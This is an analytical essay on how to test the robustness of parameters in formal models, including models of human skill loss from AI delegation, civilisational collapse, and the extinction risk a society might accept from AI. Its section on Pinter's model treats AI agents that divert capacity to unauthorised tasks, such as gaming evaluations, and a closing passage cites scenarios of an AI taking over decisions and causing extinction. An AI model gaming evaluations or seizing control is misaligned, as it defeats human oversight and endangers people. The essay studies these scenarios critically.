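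The table gives the original results and two rescaled versions. One cubes each value, and the other replaces $H$ with $1.05H/(H+0.05)$, which spreads out the low values. Both leave 0 and 1 unchanged and preserve the order of the values between them. Capability stayed above 0.80 for every $K$ below 0.80, so the first row uses 0.80.

| $K$ | Capability as reported | Cubed | Low values spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
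| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

The largest drop is between 0.85 and 0.90 on the reported scale, between 0.80 and 0.85 on the cubed scale, and between 0.90 and 0.95 on the other scale. Rescaling each person's capability before taking the average would give different numbers again. The location of $K^*$ therefore fails the test unless someone can show that equal steps in $H$ represent equal differences in capability.

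The model's percentages also depend on the scale used to measure capability. With $K$ at 0.9, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which Park and colleagues report as a 92% increase. The same increase is about 600% when capability is cubed, and 13% on the scale that spreads out low values. On all three scales, more mandatory practice left people more capable at every level the researchers tried, and so did more frequent AI failures.

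Relabelling the values of $H$ also preserves the two possible futures, because it does not create or remove steady states. For every $K$ below 1, the equations have one stable state with full capability and no delegation, and another with full delegation and no capability.

### The threshold and the starting point

When there are two stable states, the outcome depends on where a society starts, as it can in HANDY. In the equations, full capability stops being a stable state only when $K$ reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier threshold in their simulation to random fluctuations, which push people towards dependence before $K$ reaches 1. But their starting values, with capability around 0.8 and delegation around 10%, can produce a collapse even without fluctuations.

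Delegation shrinks only when $H$ is greater than $K + (\delta/\gamma)D$. In the baseline, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5, so their ratio is 1. If $K$ is 0.9 and people start by delegating 10% of tasks, $H$ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so delegation grows until people delegate every task. If they start by delegating 1% of tasks, $H$ passes the required level after about 25 steps, delegation dies out, and capability approaches its maximum. A threshold in AI capability should therefore be reported with the starting level of delegation.

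The model has six parameters. Four are rates with the same unit, so the pi theorem leaves five ratios, $K$, $\varepsilon$, $\beta/\alpha$, $\gamma/\alpha$ and $\delta/\alpha$. Multiplying all four rates by ten would only speed up the model's changes tenfold. Park and colleagues varied $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and scope one at a time, and $K^*$ stayed between 0.825 and 0.925. Scope, the share of tasks that AI can perform, is a setting in the simulations but does not appear in the printed equations.

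The sweeps are weaker evidence than this narrow range suggests. None of them varied the starting level of delegation, and according to the supplement, they date from an earlier version with different baseline values. As a result, the headline threshold of 0.855, found with a scope of 0.7, lies outside the range of 0.865 to 0.925 that the sweep gives for scopes between 0.3 and 0.9.

The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ also determines whether skill takes longer to recover than to lose. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their equations do not support this. Under full delegation, capability falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in about $3.9/\beta$ time steps. If people then stop delegating altogether, it rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about $3.9/\alpha$. Recovery over this range is therefore slower than loss only if people forget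 faster than they learn. With the baseline values of 0.03 for $\beta$ and 0.05 for $\alpha$, the loss takes 130 steps and the recovery 78.

The supplement gives about 2,000 steps for skill to recover from zero to 0.5, but that figure, $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, assumes that people keep learning at the initial, slowest rate. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps. A sensitivity analysis in the same paper gives 77.8, which is close to the time for a recovery from 0.01. Dependence may still last as long as the AI is available and people prefer to use it, but that doesn't mean skill cannot return once the AI is gone.

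### What the data can fix

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate $\beta$ from four studies of people who had relied on a tool.

| Skill | Reported loss | Period | Estimated $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Finding polyps with AI assistance | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week |
| Spatial memory with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 a month |
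| Flying with an autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month |

Each estimate uses one loss to fix one number, so the model could have matched any loss. Park and colleagues concede that this leaves no room for a test. They also write that the estimates span a factor of about 25, but 0.047 per session and 0.002 per month are in different units and cannot be compared directly. The rate for endoscopists is about 0.087 per month, already more than 40 times the rate for pilots. Comparing the students' rate with these would require knowing how many sessions they had per month.

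They fixed the learning rate $\alpha$ at 1 for these estimates, but none of the four losses measures it, and a rate of 1 per session is very different from 1 per month. The simulations use an $\alpha$ of 0.05. A $\beta$ of 0.02 therefore means that forgetting runs at 2% of the speed of learning in the estimates and at 40% in the simulations.

The broader test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues used each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation and fitted three parameters, shared across countries, to 102 scores. The model accounted for 94.6% of the variation. Separate straight lines for each country accounted for 98.1% with 30 parameters, and exponential curves for 96.1% with 16. The model had the best score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters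 and on which lower is better. It scored 521, compared with 541 for the straight lines and 547 for the exponential curves.

That comparison is probably unfair to the alternatives. Each country's path needs a starting level, and three shared parameters cannot supply fifteen different starting levels, so the fit presumably takes them from the data. Counting them as parameters would add about 69 to the model's score and put it last. The fit also treats a PISA score of zero as zero capability, but a pupil who scores zero may still know some mathematics.

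Even a perfect fit would not test the threshold, because the fit uses only the first equation and $K$ appears only in the second. The fit does give a value of about 0.3 for $\beta/\alpha$, which is inside the range of 0.2 to 2 that Park and colleagues swept. They nevertheless regard the PISA value of $\beta$, 0.004, as below the range they swept and therefore further from danger.

To locate current AI on the scale, Park and colleagues divided AI systems' scores by those of human experts on four tests, capped each result at 1 and took the average. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.86, just above the threshold. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its average to 0.83, just below the threshold. The newest system they included, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, scored 0.96. The second equation subtracts $H$ from $K$, so the two must be on the same scale, but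 no procedure places a language model's exam results on the same scale as a pilot's loss of skill. Park and colleagues describe $K^*$ as a hypothesis derived from the model.

### A threshold that depends on the graph

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the effect of people's dependence on the AI itself. As people write less of their own material, AI developers train new models on poorer data. The variables are human cognition $H$, data quality $Q$ and model capability $M$, and $u$ is the share of thinking that people hand over. With the relations used in their simulation, and with letters unrelated to those above, the equations are

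$$\dot H = a(1-u) - buH + r_H, \qquad \dot Q = cH - d\alpha uM + r_Q, \qquad \dot M = eQ - f\alpha\beta uM + r_M$$

The three $r$ terms stand for outside help, such as education or careful selection of data. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and ran it in three illustrative settings without fitting them to data. They report that a healthy steady state loses its stability at a critical level of reliance, $u_c$, through a transcritical bifurcation, in which two steady states meet and exchange stability.

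These equations cannot produce an exchange of stability between two steady states, because for any fixed $u$ above zero they are linear and have exactly one steady state, which is always stable when the parameters are positive. Unless $u$ is exactly zero, the "enhancement" regime, in which all three variables keep growing, is a run that has not had time to settle.

Without outside help, the steady level of human cognition is $(1-u)/u$ in units of $a/b$, where $u$ is the share of their thinking that people hand over. The level is 9 when they hand over a tenth, 4 at a fifth and 1 at a half. Data quality and model capability also decline smoothly as $u$ rises, so the claim that more reliance lowers all three holds for all positive parameter values. Wu and colleagues place the threshold $u_c$ where the slope of the data quality curve changes most. On the exact curve, the slope is steepest and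 changes fastest at the smallest $u$ plotted, so extending the graph to smaller $u$ would lower the threshold.

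## Testing the conclusion over the whole range of parameter values

Rewriting a model in terms of ratios leaves fewer parameters to vary. But the tester still has to choose which values to try, and whether to vary the parameters one at a time, as Park and colleagues did, or together.

The parameters' ranges form a box, called the parameter space, with one dimension for each parameter. With two parameters, the box is a rectangle. Each point in the box is a complete set of values, and a conclusion has full parameter robustness if it holds at every point. This can sometimes be proved with algebra. Changing one parameter at a time tests only a few lines through the middle of the box, while sampling all the parameters together tests points scattered throughout it. Scenario discovery uses such a sample to look for the region where the conclusion fails.

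### A condition that covers every value

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. It values both the firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely the economy is to suffer a shared loss, which destroys part of its output but does not cause extinction.

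When agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarce and wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful work earns more, which discourages further diversion. But more diversion also makes a loss more likely, which lowers expected profit without changing the agents' scores and so encourages further diversion. If the second effect is strong enough, the economy can have several equilibria, meaning levels of diversion that agents choose when they expect that same level. With one illustrative set of values, Pinter found equilibria at about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity.

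Pinter also proved that there is only one equilibrium whenever

$$\frac{\xi(1-\rho)(A+b_0)}{4(1-\gamma)} < 1$$

Here $A$ is total capacity, $\xi$ measures how steeply the risk of a loss rises with diversion, and $\rho$ is the share of income people keep after a loss. The exponent $\gamma$ measures how strongly output depends on useful AI work, and $b_0$ sets how quickly extra diversion stops improving the agent's score. The proof compares the diversion agents expect with the diversion they then choose. An equilibrium is a point where the two are equal. The left side of the condition is an upper limit on how much chosen diversion rises when expected diversion rises by one unit. If the rise is always less than one unit, there can be at most one equilibrium.

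The weight that agents give to their scores does not appear in the condition, so no value of the weight can produce a second equilibrium while the condition holds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an economy that violates it may still have only one equilibrium.

Pinter had no measurements to put into the condition, so he asked four families of language models, three times each, for plausible values in a hypothetical economy of 10,000 software firms. He fixed $\gamma$ at 0.1 and set both $A$ and $b_0$ to 1. The twelve central assessments gave values between 0.0042 and 0.0202 for the left side, at most about a fiftieth of the limit. With those fixed values, the condition holds whenever diverting a tenth of capacity carries less than a 16.5% chance of a loss. This is true whatever people keep afterwards and however much agents care about their scores, which no finite number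 of simulation runs could prove.

### Sampling all the parameters together

Few models are simple enough for such a proof. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing a value for every parameter at random, running the model, and repeating. This avoids running the model on a full grid, which would take ten billion runs for ten values of each of ten parameters.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a small number of runs evenly across each parameter's range. For 100 runs, an analyst divides each range into 100 equal slices, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values of different parameters at random. Most combinations of slices remain untested.

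A random sample can miss a small region where the conclusion fails. If the conclusion fails in 0.1% of the box, 1,000 independent random draws have a 37% chance of missing every failure. A thousand draws without a failure are therefore good evidence that the conclusion fails in less than about 0.3% of the box, but they do not show that it never fails.

A calculation about extraterrestrial life shows how much sampling all the parameters can matter. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the absence of any sign of it. One proposed explanation is that civilisations destroy themselves before anyone can detect them, which would be a bad sign for humanity. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating very uncertain numbers as known.

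"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. The factors are uncorrelated, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Each factor averages 0.1, and the product of the nine averages is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about $e^{-100}$, or $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$.

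Sandberg and colleagues then drew all nine factors at random, many times over. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws.

The average expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. A few draws with thousands of civilisations pull that average up. The median draw gives about 9, and about a quarter give less than 1. For an expected number $N$, the chance of an empty galaxy is about $e^{-N}$, so nearly all the chance of emptiness comes from draws with a small $N$. Averaging the factors first removes those draws from the calculation.

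Sandberg and colleagues found a similar effect when they recombined published estimates for the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The median was 100 civilisations, but 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one. They conclude that a silent galaxy is no reason to be pessimistic about humanity's survival.

### Which parameters matter

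Once all the parameters vary together, an analyst can ask how much each contributes to the spread in the results. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the output $Y$. For independent parameters $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, the first-order index of $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To estimate it, one holds $X_i$ at some value, averages the output over all the other parameters, and repeats this for many values of $X_i$. The index measures how much those averages vary. The total index also includes the effects that $X_i$ has only in combination with other parameters:

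$$S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ means every parameter except $X_i$.

In the toy galaxy, where $Y$ is the expected number of civilisations, each factor has a first-order index of 2.7% and a total index of 27%. The nine first-order indices add up to only 24%, so combinations of factors account for the remaining 76% of the variance. An analyst who saw only the first-order indices might dismiss every factor as unimportant, but a parameter is safe to ignore only if its total index is close to zero.

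Sobol indices also depend on the scale of the output. On a logarithmic scale, the product of nine factors becomes a sum, so the interactions disappear and each factor's first-order and total indices are both 11%. The variance of the number of civilisations mostly reflects draws in which life is abundant, whereas the paradox concerns draws in which it is absent. For a yes-or-no conclusion, it is better to set $Y$ to 1 where the conclusion holds and 0 where it fails.

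### Searching for the region where a conclusion fails

Scenario discovery starts from a large sample in which the analyst has marked every run where the conclusion fails. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the failures, usually a smaller box such as "income kept below 40% and chance of a loss above 20%". A good box has high coverage (it contains most of the failures) and high density (most of the runs inside it are failures). Critics can then use evidence to discuss which of the box's boundaries they find implausible, without first agreeing on a probability for every parameter.

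Pinter searched by hand for a case in which the conclusion fails. The language models supplied 36 scenarios besides their central assessments, and 34 of these satisfied the algebraic condition. The other two violated it but still had a single equilibrium, with loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Every proposed combination therefore gave a single equilibrium.

He then picked three values within the ranges one GPT response had given. The chance of a loss when agents divert a tenth of capacity was 30%, people kept 30% of their income after a loss, and the agent's weight on its score relative to profit was 0.24. This combination has three equilibria, with diversion at zero, 8.5% and 28%. The middle one is unstable because small errors in expectations grow. The risk of a common loss is zero at the first equilibrium and about 63% at the third.

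No respondent proposed this combination, and Pinter does not claim it is likely. But it shows that the single equilibrium does not hold throughout the ranges that the response gave as plausible.

### Why one parameter at a time is a weak test

A test that changed one value at a time would have missed Pinter's counterexample. The table gives the results of Pinter's equations for every combination of the three changes to the central assessment in the same GPT response, which had a weight of 0.26, a 0.5% chance of a loss and 85% of income kept.

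| Values changed | Left side of the condition | Equilibrium diversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2.0% |
| Weight to 0.24 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Chance of a loss to 30% | 0.30 | 2.7% |
| Income kept to 30% | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Weight and chance of a loss | 0.30 | 0 |
| Weight and income kept | 0.02 | 0 |
| Chance of a loss and income kept | 1.39 | 40% |
| All three | 1.39 | 0, 8.5% or 28% |

Changing any one value moves diversion by at most two percentage points. Changing both the chance of a loss and the income kept after one raises diversion to 40%, because risk strongly encourages diversion only if a loss is both likely and severe. Three equilibria appear only if the agent also cares slightly less about its score than in the central assessment. Otherwise it diverts some capacity even when nobody expects a loss, so zero diversion is no longer an equilibrium.

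Changing one parameter at a time leaves most combinations of values untested. Suppose an analyst rescales every range to the same length, so that the box becomes a cube, and starts from the centre. Changing one parameter moves the point straight towards a face of the cube, so it never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, which fills $\pi/4$ of the square, or 79%. In ten dimensions it fills $\pi^5/(120 \times 1024)$ of the cube, about 0.25%. The rest of the cube lies towards the corners, where several parameters are far from their central values at once. The test covers even less than 0.25%, because it only checks points on ten lines within the sphere.

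The toy galaxy has nine parameters. If eight stay at 0.1 and only the ninth varies between 0 and 0.2, the average chance of an empty galaxy is 0.5%. That is far more than $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ but still about 40 times too low.

Changing one parameter at a time takes little computation and makes it easy to see the cause of each change in the result. It can also refute a universal claim. It can show that a conclusion is robust only if the parameters do not interact, and establishing that requires either algebra or runs that change several parameters at once.

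### A share of the box is not a probability

As with the ratio $h/d$, the share of sampled runs in which a conclusion holds depends on the scale on which the analyst treats all values as equally likely. Holding in 90% of runs therefore does not make a conclusion 90% likely to be true.

Suppose we know only that the constant hazard rate $h$ lies between 0.001% and 1% a year. The conclusion to test is that humanity has a better than even chance of surviving 1,000 years. This holds when $h$ is below 0.069% a year.

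If the analyst samples $h$ evenly on a linear scale, the conclusion holds in about 7% of the runs. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to 0.001–0.01%, 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1%, it holds in 61%. Neither figure can be treated as the probability that the conclusion holds without a reason to believe that the real hazard is distributed the way the analyst sampled it.

The toy galaxy is just as sensitive. Sampling each factor evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.002 and 0.2 raises the chance of an empty galaxy from 21% to about 99%, even though this range excludes the smallest values. The 21% is a genuine probability only because Sandberg and colleagues stipulate that an even spread between 0 and 0.2 is the true state of knowledge. For real estimates, one has to defend the distribution. They argue, for instance, that uncertainty about how often life begins covers at least 200 orders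 of magnitude. Sampling such a range evenly on an ordinary scale would put 90% of the draws in the top order of magnitude and practically ignore the possibility that life is very rare.

The same caution applies to the language models' scenarios. Each of the 36 gave a single equilibrium, but they were not drawn from a distribution, so, as Pinter also says, they don't show that multiple equilibria are improbable.

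### Sampling around a fixed hazard

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for human civilisation over 1,000 years. In each future, technology grows by a fixed amount every year while a stock of resources shrinks. Civilisation collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes, and the chance of a disaster is the same every year. It then lies dormant for some decades and restarts with part of its original resources. The main result, the duty cycle, is the share of the 1,000 years in which civilisation is active, and it ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across the ten futures.

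They ran each future 200 times and varied five inputs only slightly. The resource stock, the depletion rate, the share of technology that survives a collapse and the share of resources that returns each varied by about 5%, and the length of dormancy varied by about ten years. They kept the growth rate and the chance of disaster, which they call the existential hazard, fixed within each future. They fixed the hazard to make it easier to tell collapses caused by outside shocks from those caused by internal weakness.

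That is a fair reason, but the results then mostly follow from the chosen values. In the future called Living with the Land, 600 units of resources last 240 years at 2.5 units a year. Civilisation then alternates between 100 years of dormancy and 24 years of activity, so it is active for 384 of the 1,000 years, or 38.4%. The average over the 200 runs was 38.1%. In two other futures nothing collapsed, because the depletion rate and the hazard were zero. In a third, called Transhumanism, resources could not run out in time and the hazard was 0.05% a year. The survival formula alone gives a 61% chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 years, and about two-thirds of the runs avoided it.

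Blanco and colleagues concede that the values behind the recovery inputs "are not based on empirical observation". Varying a guess by 5% shows how sensitive the model is to small changes in it, but doesn't account for how uncertain the guess is.

Blanco and colleagues did vary the hazard in a separate analysis, where they changed one parameter at a time across much wider ranges. The hazard ranged from zero to 0.5% a year, the depletion rate from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year, and the share of resources recovered from 10% to 80%. Depletion and recovery had the largest effects in every collapse-prone future except one, where the hazard had the largest effect. They took this to suggest that reducing resource consumption may be at least as important as reducing existential hazards.

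The ranking is weaker than it looks, partly because it depends on the ranges. If the hazard's range had extended to 2% a year, its effect would have been larger. The parameters also interact. In the future called Ouroboros, the hazard is zero, so cutting depletion from 1.3 to 0.1 units a year prevents every collapse. With a hazard of 0.5% a year, the same cut would leave only a 0.7% chance of avoiding collapse for 1,000 years. The value of saving resources therefore depends on the hazard, and varying one parameter at a time cannot reveal that.

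A larger problem is that civilisation in this model always recovers. Blanco and colleagues use the term "existential hazard" for something that causes a temporary collapse, not extinction or another permanent loss. The share of resources recovered also has no effect until after the first collapse, so it cannot prevent or delay that collapse. If some disasters were permanent, improving recovery would not help with them, and the hazard would probably matter much more. Even sampling the hazard over its full range would not have revealed this, because the equations leave out permanent disasters.

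The paper concludes that internal structure, rather than outside shocks, explains the contrast between fragile and lasting civilisations. This does not fit its Sword of Damocles future. The initial resources there would last about 1,600 years, so a random disaster almost always causes the first collapse within the 1,000 years.

### When the values cannot change the result

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes governments that concentrate on visible crises and hand more and more decisions to advanced AI. Officials lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, which leads to further delegation. The model tracks human capacity $C$ from year to year:

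$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,\big(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{unused}]\big)$$

$D$ is the share of decisions that people delegate, $\delta$ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and $\alpha$ is an additional loss in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo argues that below some threshold, rebuilding the lost capacity is no longer feasible.

Sahoo tested three sets of values.

| Case | $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | Years until the threshold |
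|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 |
| Aggressive | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 |

All three led to the threshold, and Sahoo concluded that its existence is "not an artifact of specific parameters".

Three points are few, even for two parameters, and both rates rise together across them, so the test does not cover a high $\delta$ with a low $\alpha$ or the reverse. The ranges also do not cover some of the evidence that Sahoo cites. One experiment reportedly found that people's ability to correct an AI fell by 10–15% a month under sustained reliance. That compounds to a loss of more than 70% over a year, whereas the largest $\delta$ in the test is 15% a year.

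Better sampling would not have helped, because capacity can never rise in this model. Both rates are positive and delegation cannot be negative, so the expression in brackets never exceeds 1. If people always delegate at least some fixed share of decisions, capacity shrinks towards zero for every allowed value of $\delta$ and $\alpha$ and eventually falls below any positive threshold, with the values determining only when this happens.

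This result is in one sense stronger than Sahoo's test, because it covers the whole parameter space, but it follows from leaving recovery out of the equation. A threshold of irreversibility should mark the level of capacity below which people can't recover, and in this equation they can't recover from any level. If people instead regained 5% of their missing capacity every year, then under full delegation and complete disuse, with the baseline rates, capacity would settle at about 23% of its maximum. Whether it crossed the threshold would then depend on where the threshold lay.

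The comparison of remedies has the same weakness. Sahoo reports that standard safeguards, such as formal ways to contest AI decisions, only delay the loss, while a full redesign of institutions lets capacity recover. The printed equation cannot produce a recovery under any policy, so the simulation of the redesign must include something the equation lacks. Unless the simulations of the standard safeguards also included it, the comparison does not show that those safeguards are inadequate.

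## Replacing the equations: utility curves and the time path of risk

Sahoo's equation had no term for recovery, so no choice of values could make capacity recover. A tester has to replace the equation to find an assumption of that kind.

The tester first lists the model's functional forms, then, for each one, chooses a reasonable alternative and derives the conclusion again. An alternative is reasonable only if it fits what is known about the real quantity. If a new curve also changes, say, how much people value their lives today, the comparison mixes the effect of the curve's shape with the effect of a different starting value.

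Two models show how this works. One is about how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI, and the other is about how valuable it is to reduce existential risk this century.

| Model | What the equation describes | Original form | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and growth | Utility from consumption | A logarithm, which has no ceiling | Curves with a ceiling |
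| AI and growth | Ordinary deaths | Unaffected by AI | The death rate halves |
| AI and growth | Extinction risk over time | Constant while the AI runs | It fades, comes all at once, comes later, or rises with consumption |
| Value of reducing risk | Risk in later centuries | The same as now | It falls after some centuries, or falls and returns |
| Value of reducing risk | Value of later centuries | The same as now | It grows |

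### Forty years of growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that can run an advanced AI for $T$ years. Consumption per person grows at a rate $g$ while the AI runs, and the hazard rate for extinction is $h$. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the new amount for ever. Being dead counts as zero utility. Expected welfare is then proportional to

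$$e^{-hT}\,u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

where $c_0$ is consumption today and $u$ is the utility a person gets from a year's consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best $T$.

One more year of AI brings a chance $h$ of losing $u(c)$. It also raises consumption by a fraction $g$, which adds $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain:

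$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{h}$$

The quantity $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life there is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. The $250,000 comes from dividing the roughly $10 million that economists typically assign to the life of a 40-year-old by the 40 years they have left.

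If utility is a constant plus the logarithm of consumption, $c\,u'(c)$ equals 1 and $v$ is simply the utility. It starts at today's value, $v_0$, and rises by $g$ with each year of AI. Setting $v_0 + gT$ equal to $g/h$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{h} - \frac{v_0}{g}, \qquad \text{total risk} = 1 - e^{-hT} = 1 - e^{-(1 - v_0 h/g)}$$

With $h$ at 1%, $g$ at 10% and $v_0$ at 6, the best $T$ is 100 minus 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. The accepted risk depends only on $v_0$ and the ratio $h/g$, so halving the hazard to 0.5% and growth to 5% would give the same 33%, spread over 80 years.

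Jones calls his hazards "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. At a hazard of 2%, $g/h$ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. The formula also has the odd consequence that society accepts more total risk from a safer machine, because it runs the machine for so much longer. At a hazard of 0.1%, the best $T$ is 940 years and the total risk is 61%. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk rises towards 63%.

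### A ceiling on utility

The logarithm has no upper limit, so multiplying consumption by ten always adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Economists often use a more general family of curves,

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. The logarithm is the case where $\gamma$ is 1. When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility can never exceed $\bar u$. For each $\gamma$, Jones chooses $\bar u$ so that a year of life today is still worth 6 years of consumption, which keeps the comparison fair.

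With $\gamma$ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is $7 - 1/c$ and $v$ is $7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when $c$ is 11/7, or 1.57. At 10% growth this takes 4.5 years, and the risk is 4.4%. With $\gamma$ at 3, $v$ is $6.5c^2 - 0.5$, which reaches 10 when $c$ is 1.27, after 2.4 years. These figures match the published ones.

| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | Consumption multiplied by | Years of AI | Total risk | Highest total risk for any $h$ and $g$ |
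|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 2.9% |

The last column comes from searching over every value of $h/g$ while keeping $v_0$ at 6. It shows that the caution at higher risk aversion does not depend on the invented hazard or the growth rate. The value of life does matter, since the limit for $\gamma = 2$ would rise from 5.4% to about 10% if a year of life were worth 3 years of consumption instead of 6.

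The caution arises because people who are already fairly rich have little left to gain. When $\gamma$ is 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth, whereas extinction would reduce it to zero.

If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, society should start the AI only if $g/h$ is above $v_0$. This threshold is the same for every $\gamma$ in that range because it uses only today's value of life. With growth of 10%, the hazard has to be below 1.67% a year. The shape of the utility curve then determines only how long to keep running the AI. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the rule can fail because $v$ falls as people get richer, and running the AI for ever may be best even if the first years are not worth the risk.

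People within a society may also disagree about whether to start the AI. With $\gamma$ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the average. At a hazard of 2%, that person would want to run the AI for about five years, while the average person would not start it.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In his second model, Jones changes the structure so that society faces a one-off chance of extinction when it adopts AI, and growth afterwards takes place over time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The discount rate, after subtracting the birth rate, is 1%. The table gives the highest one-off risk at which AI is still worth adopting. The first row uses a risk aversion of 1.01, which makes utility nearly logarithmic.

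| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 35% in the first column is close to the simple model's 33% partly by coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. The 33% is the total risk at the best stopping point, while the 35% is the most risk that society would tolerate. In the simple model, society would accept up to a 40% risk for a single gamble that raised consumption 55-fold. In both models, a ceiling on utility greatly reduces the acceptable risk.

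The second column shows whether the conclusion holds under the most generous growth possible, which is infinite consumption. With logarithmic or less curved utility, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. With $\gamma$ at 2, society would accept a risk of 1 in 7 if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling on utility, which halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

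Lower mortality raises the acceptable risk again. If the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the model's discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. A constant yearly benefit is then worth a third more, so society could lose a quarter of that new value in expectation and be no worse off. With $\gamma$ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of 26% even if AI did nothing for growth. The ceiling on utility does not limit this gain, because people get more years of life instead of more consumption per year.

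The conclusion that bounded utility makes society very cautious therefore depends on the assumption that AI does not lengthen lives. Varying only the growth rate would not have revealed this.

The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions about population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also make the population grow faster for ever. When he reduces the discount rate, net of births, to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption and a halved death rate rises above 90%, even with $\gamma$ at 3. This is mostly because halving the death rate cuts the overall discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future 11 times as valuable. He checked the result with a model in which the same number of people are born each year and the future is not discounted. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%. Without any fall in mortality, less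 discounting lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% when $\gamma$ is 2.

Jones mentions two further alternatives that could make society more cautious. Society might wait until safety research has reduced the risk. It might also regard a 10% chance that everyone dies as worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though his models treat the two as equal.

### When the risk arrives

The simple model also assumes a constant hazard, and the effect of changing that assumption depends on the utility curve. Suppose that people learn to manage the AI as they use it, so that the hazard starts at 1% and falls exponentially at 1% a year. With logarithmic utility, the value of another year of growth now always exceeds the risk, so society never stops the AI and the total risk rises from 33% to 63%. With bounded utility ($\gamma$ at 2), society stops before the hazard has fallen much, so the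 results barely change. It stops after about 5 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk rises from 4.4% to 4.7%.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) examine several other time paths, in which an AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, people die out immediately. If its goals are right at first but nobody can correct them later, extinction may come decades later. The hazard may also rise with consumption, because growth has dangerous side effects that the AI fails to control.

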